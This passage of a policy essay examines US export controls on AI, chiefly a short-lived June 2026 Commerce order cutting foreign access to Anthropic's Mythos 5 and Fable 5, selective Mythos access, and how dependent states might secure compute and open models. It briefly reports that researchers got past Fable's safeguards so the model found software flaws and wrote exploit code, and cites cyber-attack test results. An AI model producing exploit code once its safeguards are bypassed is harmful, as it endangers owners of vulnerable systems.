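| Closed model weights | License required above the training threshold | No license under 4E091 |
| Ways to gain better terms | Security assurances, which could double the cap, or approval of individual data centers | Individual licenses or negotiation with the United States |

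The newer criterion is easier to connect with the countries chosen. Public allegations of diversion had involved Singapore and Malaysia, and analysts had warned since 2025 that smuggling would move to countries without license requirements. But BIS did not publish its evidence for each country, and in November 2026 Brazil's government knew little more about why the country had been placed where it was than Poland's had in January 2025.

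Without a cap, a Malaysian company can in theory obtain more chips than under the diffusion rule. But it also has less certainty, because lenders can plan around a published cap, even a low one. The Malaysian financing deals stalled while nobody knew what the new controls would be.

In its summary of the new rule, BIS explained how a country could join the list but not how one could leave. A country's status can improve, as the United Arab Emirates' did in July 2026, when BIS moved it from D:4 to A:5, the group for close partners, and exempted approved Emirati buyers from chip licenses. Singapore could fairly quickly offer stronger enforcement against diversion, one of BIS's reasons for upgrading the UAE. Brazil would find it harder to know what to offer, because BIS had not said what it was worried about.

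## 2026: export licenses for frontier models and the choices of dependent states

The diffusion rule restricted chips and model weights but left people around the world free to use American AI models through apps and APIs. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted that use for the first time. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could access the company's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

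Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and foreign persons "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It therefore applied even to a French engineer on a temporary visa in California and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality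 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave no details. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

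Anthropic repeated the tests and found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same. If that finding is correct, the order did little to keep this ability from China. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

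### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Export regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company privately that it needs a license if its goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

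It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Since 2009, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside its rules. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not release it.

BIS does not count giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the reply the government could make that a foreign company can distill a model by collecting its answers. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS lacked that power.

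The diffusion rule's classification for model weights, 4E091, would not have helped much as another legal basis, because Fable's users never received the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay ruled it out because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025, but 4E091 was still in the regulations.

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

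### How allies lost and regained access

The order treated close allies and rivals alike. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Foreign businesses that had built the models into their work stopped partway through tasks. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier.

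The European Commission objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). She had used almost the same words about the diffusion rule in January 2025. The timing was awkward for Brussels, which, according to Euronews, was preparing to join Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain partnership.

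The Commission took its case to the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. French President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian that week. Newsday (2026) reported that he welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) described talks there about releasing advanced models through trusted partners.

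On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos for a list of approved American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained restricted.

He withdrew both controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risks and the department's work with Anthropic, but did not mention the allies' complaints. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign organizations could have Mythos.

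The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, reports of serious attempts to bypass safeguards, and computing power for testing. Foreign users regained access to Fable, but their governments had not helped set the terms.

BIS did not rule out acting again. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that letters like this one did not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments that ordinary license applications receive. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process, so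 it is not fully voluntary.

### Access decided by a company

Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier model. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

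Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. European governments were largely left out. The Decoder reported that of eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

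British banks were an early exception. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to give them access to Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). European Commission officials arranged to visit the company in San Francisco in late May to ask for the model (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get it.

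On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The Financial Times reported that NATO was also getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order. The Next Web listed ENISA and NATO among the organizations that lost access, but the same article described ENISA as still negotiating for it.

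The US government had influenced Anthropic's choices before issuing any order. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in the spring the White House told the company it opposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that it had enough computing power and was discussing new participants with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). It later chose the larger June group after working with officials and others for several weeks. Although the decision was Anthropic's, a foreign agency hoping to join would have been wise to talk to Washington as well.

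Early access to a model helps defenders only if they act on it in time. Commey, whose model of delay also covers this kind of release, counts the head start as real if the chosen defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

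μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With λ at 0.95, as in Commey's earlier example, defenders who take six months on average (μ = 2) have about a 52% chance if the window also lasts six months. An excluded hospital in Portugal would benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixed a flaw in software it uses, but it could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws.

### What changed after the diffusion rule

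BIS had been willing to let foreigners use models through APIs because the developer could monitor users and cut off their access. Anthropic used that ability to comply with the June 2026 order within hours. A Polish company that ran a copy of the weights on its own machines could have kept working, but the diffusion rule would have made such a copy very hard to get.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
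|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US government | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | US government |
| What was restricted | Advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models | Use of one model | All foreign access to two named models |
| Who had the best access | Companies based in the United States and 18 partners | About 50 organizations at first, later about 200 | Nobody at first; approved US organizations from 26 June |
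| Published criteria | General criteria for countries, detailed limits and security conditions | Importance of an organization's software, and its security | None |
| Time to adjust | Four months | Not needed, since nobody lost access | None |
| Outcome | Unenforced, then repealed in November 2026 | Existing members moved to a broader, three-level program in October 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days |

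The June order was harsher on allies than the diffusion rule, which had given 18 partners almost unrestricted access to chips. It was also harder for other countries to plan around. In 2025, a second-tier government could read the rule's caps and security conditions, but nobody outside the US government knew what would end the order on Fable.

### The case for calling the rule a preview

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, traced US controls in *Sovereign by necessity?* from chips to weights and then to the use of a running model. They argued that both the 2025 tiers and the 2026 exemptions let the United States restore access selectively and ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. On this view, the diffusion rule was an early form of an arrangement in which whoever controls frontier AI decides who else may have it.

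The United States draws this power from control of a bottleneck, which was Nvidia's chips in 2025 and a few models that only American companies could provide in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cited a Center for a New American Security index that put about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models, in the United States and China. They compared this with earlier research on how states cut rivals off from banking and communications networks that pass through their territory.

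The United States also set its criteria alone and changed them quickly. Poland learned its tier from the published rule in January 2025, and the British government could not negotiate an exemption in June 2026. The Trump administration dropped the tiers in 2025, then imposed and withdrew the order on Anthropic within three weeks in 2026. Other countries gained from two of these three changes but could not plan for any of them.

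Governments mostly bargained one at a time. Poland appealed to Vice President Vance over its tier, and the Gulf states made their own deals for chips. In June 2026, Britain and the European Commission approached the White House separately. The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the different treatment of non-US users. They did not win a joint exemption at the summit.

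The two episodes had different legal foundations, and the administration behind the June order had rejected the diffusion rule, which weakens any claim that one led to the other. But this also strengthens the broader argument in one respect, because two administrations that disagreed about the rule both decided who could use American AI technology without consulting allies.

### Would the limits on US power last?

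The diffusion rule is an imperfect preview because its caps never took effect. But a new president took office during the grace period by coincidence, and the June order shows that such coincidences offer little protection. If one AI project, private or state-run, were so far ahead that it had no close substitute, a worried government would have even less reason to give four months' notice.

American sellers also resisted both measures. Nvidia campaigned against the caps, Anthropic wanted to restore Fable, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Woodward and Rogoyski noted that AI companies increasingly depend on foreign revenue, though the order overrode that commercial interest for 18 days. Commercial interest would restrain such measures only as long as the leading project needed customers. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview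 from most buyers for safety reasons, and a state-run project might not want to sell at all.

Rival suppliers limited the harm in June 2026. CEPA, a Washington research organization, argued that European and Asian customers could switch to cheaper Chinese models, and that nobody can suddenly ban the use of an open model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in the online journal Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s but largely gave up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software.

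Woodward and Rogoyski accepted that controls may fail but pointed out that they fail slowly, and a country without the best models could suffer in the meantime. The harm would be greater if a single project had a large lead, because the open models still available would be further behind. Each month of delay would also do more harm if the leader were improving quickly.

BIS cited damage to alliances when it dropped the diffusion rule, which suggests that complaints from allies can matter. But allies had more influence in 2025, when American companies and members of Congress also wanted repeal and the new administration was not attached to the policy. In 2026, the British asked for an exemption from a measure that the administration still supported, and did not get it. If one project were far ahead, allies would lose much of their influence unless it needed their markets, data center sites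 or chipmaking equipment.

The June order may prove to be an exception. In November 2026, BIS removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights and restricted the chips that Chinese companies access remotely, but did not require licenses for models in general. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, but acknowledge that they are generalizing from a single case.

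### Building computing capacity at home

Politicians across Europe responded to the order by calling for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that they included politicians who rarely agree, such as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Macron said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case international cooperation failed.

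The Commission had presented a package of technology laws and plans on 3 June, nine days before the order. It included a second Chips Act and a four-level system for rating the sovereignty of cloud and AI services, according to DigiconAsia. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* pointed out that President Trump will have left office before many of the package's provisions are expected to take effect.

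A country that wants to train its own frontier models faces high costs. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster would need roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They cited estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown 3.5 times per year since 2020, so a country that could afford to train one model might not be able to afford the next.

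Even Britain, a rich country with strong researchers, is far behind the United States in AI computing capacity. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, whereas a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips, less than a fifth of the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, an American data center. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

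Domestic data centers do not remove the dependence that prompted countries to build them. About 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, and nearly all the advanced chips are subject to US export controls. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and still relies on American chips and licenses. But a country that owns chips is safer than one that only rents access, because the United States can block exports of new chips but cannot easily switch off installed ones.

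A country can also settle for the performance of older models. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes roughly an eighth as much. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that a determined state can always build last year's model. They recommended that countries with little AI industry spend on running and testing models instead of trying to match the leaders.

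| What a country could pay for | Rough cost | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A training cluster of 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion, plus power and staff | An independent supply of chips, and the leaders' experience |
| Domestic machines that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars | The newest closed models |
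| An open model adapted to the national language | Under $10 million per model | Frontier performance |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | A guarantee of access to the models they test |

### Open models as a fallback

An open-weight model gives a country a fallback that a foreign government cannot remotely withdraw. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the leading closed models on cybersecurity. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models.

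The gap was wider in a test of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome. The most capable closed models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have seen the full difference. An open model may therefore be good enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but not for finding the flaws a frontier model would find.

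Both producer states could also restrict open models. Beijing might stop Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, perhaps after someone used them against Chinese targets. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defense of open weights in response to reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights at home, along with enough chips to run them, because a hosting service could close as suddenly as an API. For essential services, they suggest contracts with at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and regular practice in switching to the open model.

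### Pooling resources and negotiating guarantees

Small countries can share the cost of computing power. EU members already do this through joint supercomputers and plan to do the same with the gigafactories, and the Emirates financed a supercomputer in India in 2026. Pooling makes larger machines affordable, but the partners still need imported chips and have to agree on who uses the machines first in an emergency. For example, a Portuguese hospital under attack might compete with a French one for the same machines.

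Some countries control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, and TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using this control to negotiate better access to models, but they give no example of a government doing this successfully. Cutting off supplies would work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines, existing factories would keep making chips with the ones they had, whereas Anthropic cut off its users in one evening. Dutch and Taiwanese companies also use American technology, so the United States could retaliate.

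Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing guarantees of access, similar to agreements on energy or defense supplies. The producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before acting, exempt the allies' essential users, and provide a remedy if it broke its promise. They also propose that developers keep access open for allied cybersecurity agencies and emergency responders when they have to withdraw a model from everyone else. The exemption of 26 June showed that Anthropic could restore a model to a chosen list of organizations, although those organizations were American.

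A US guarantee of access to AI would depend on future presidents honoring it. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own Galileo system despite decades of alliance. A government relying on an AI guarantee would have similar reasons to keep a fallback, even one that performed worse.
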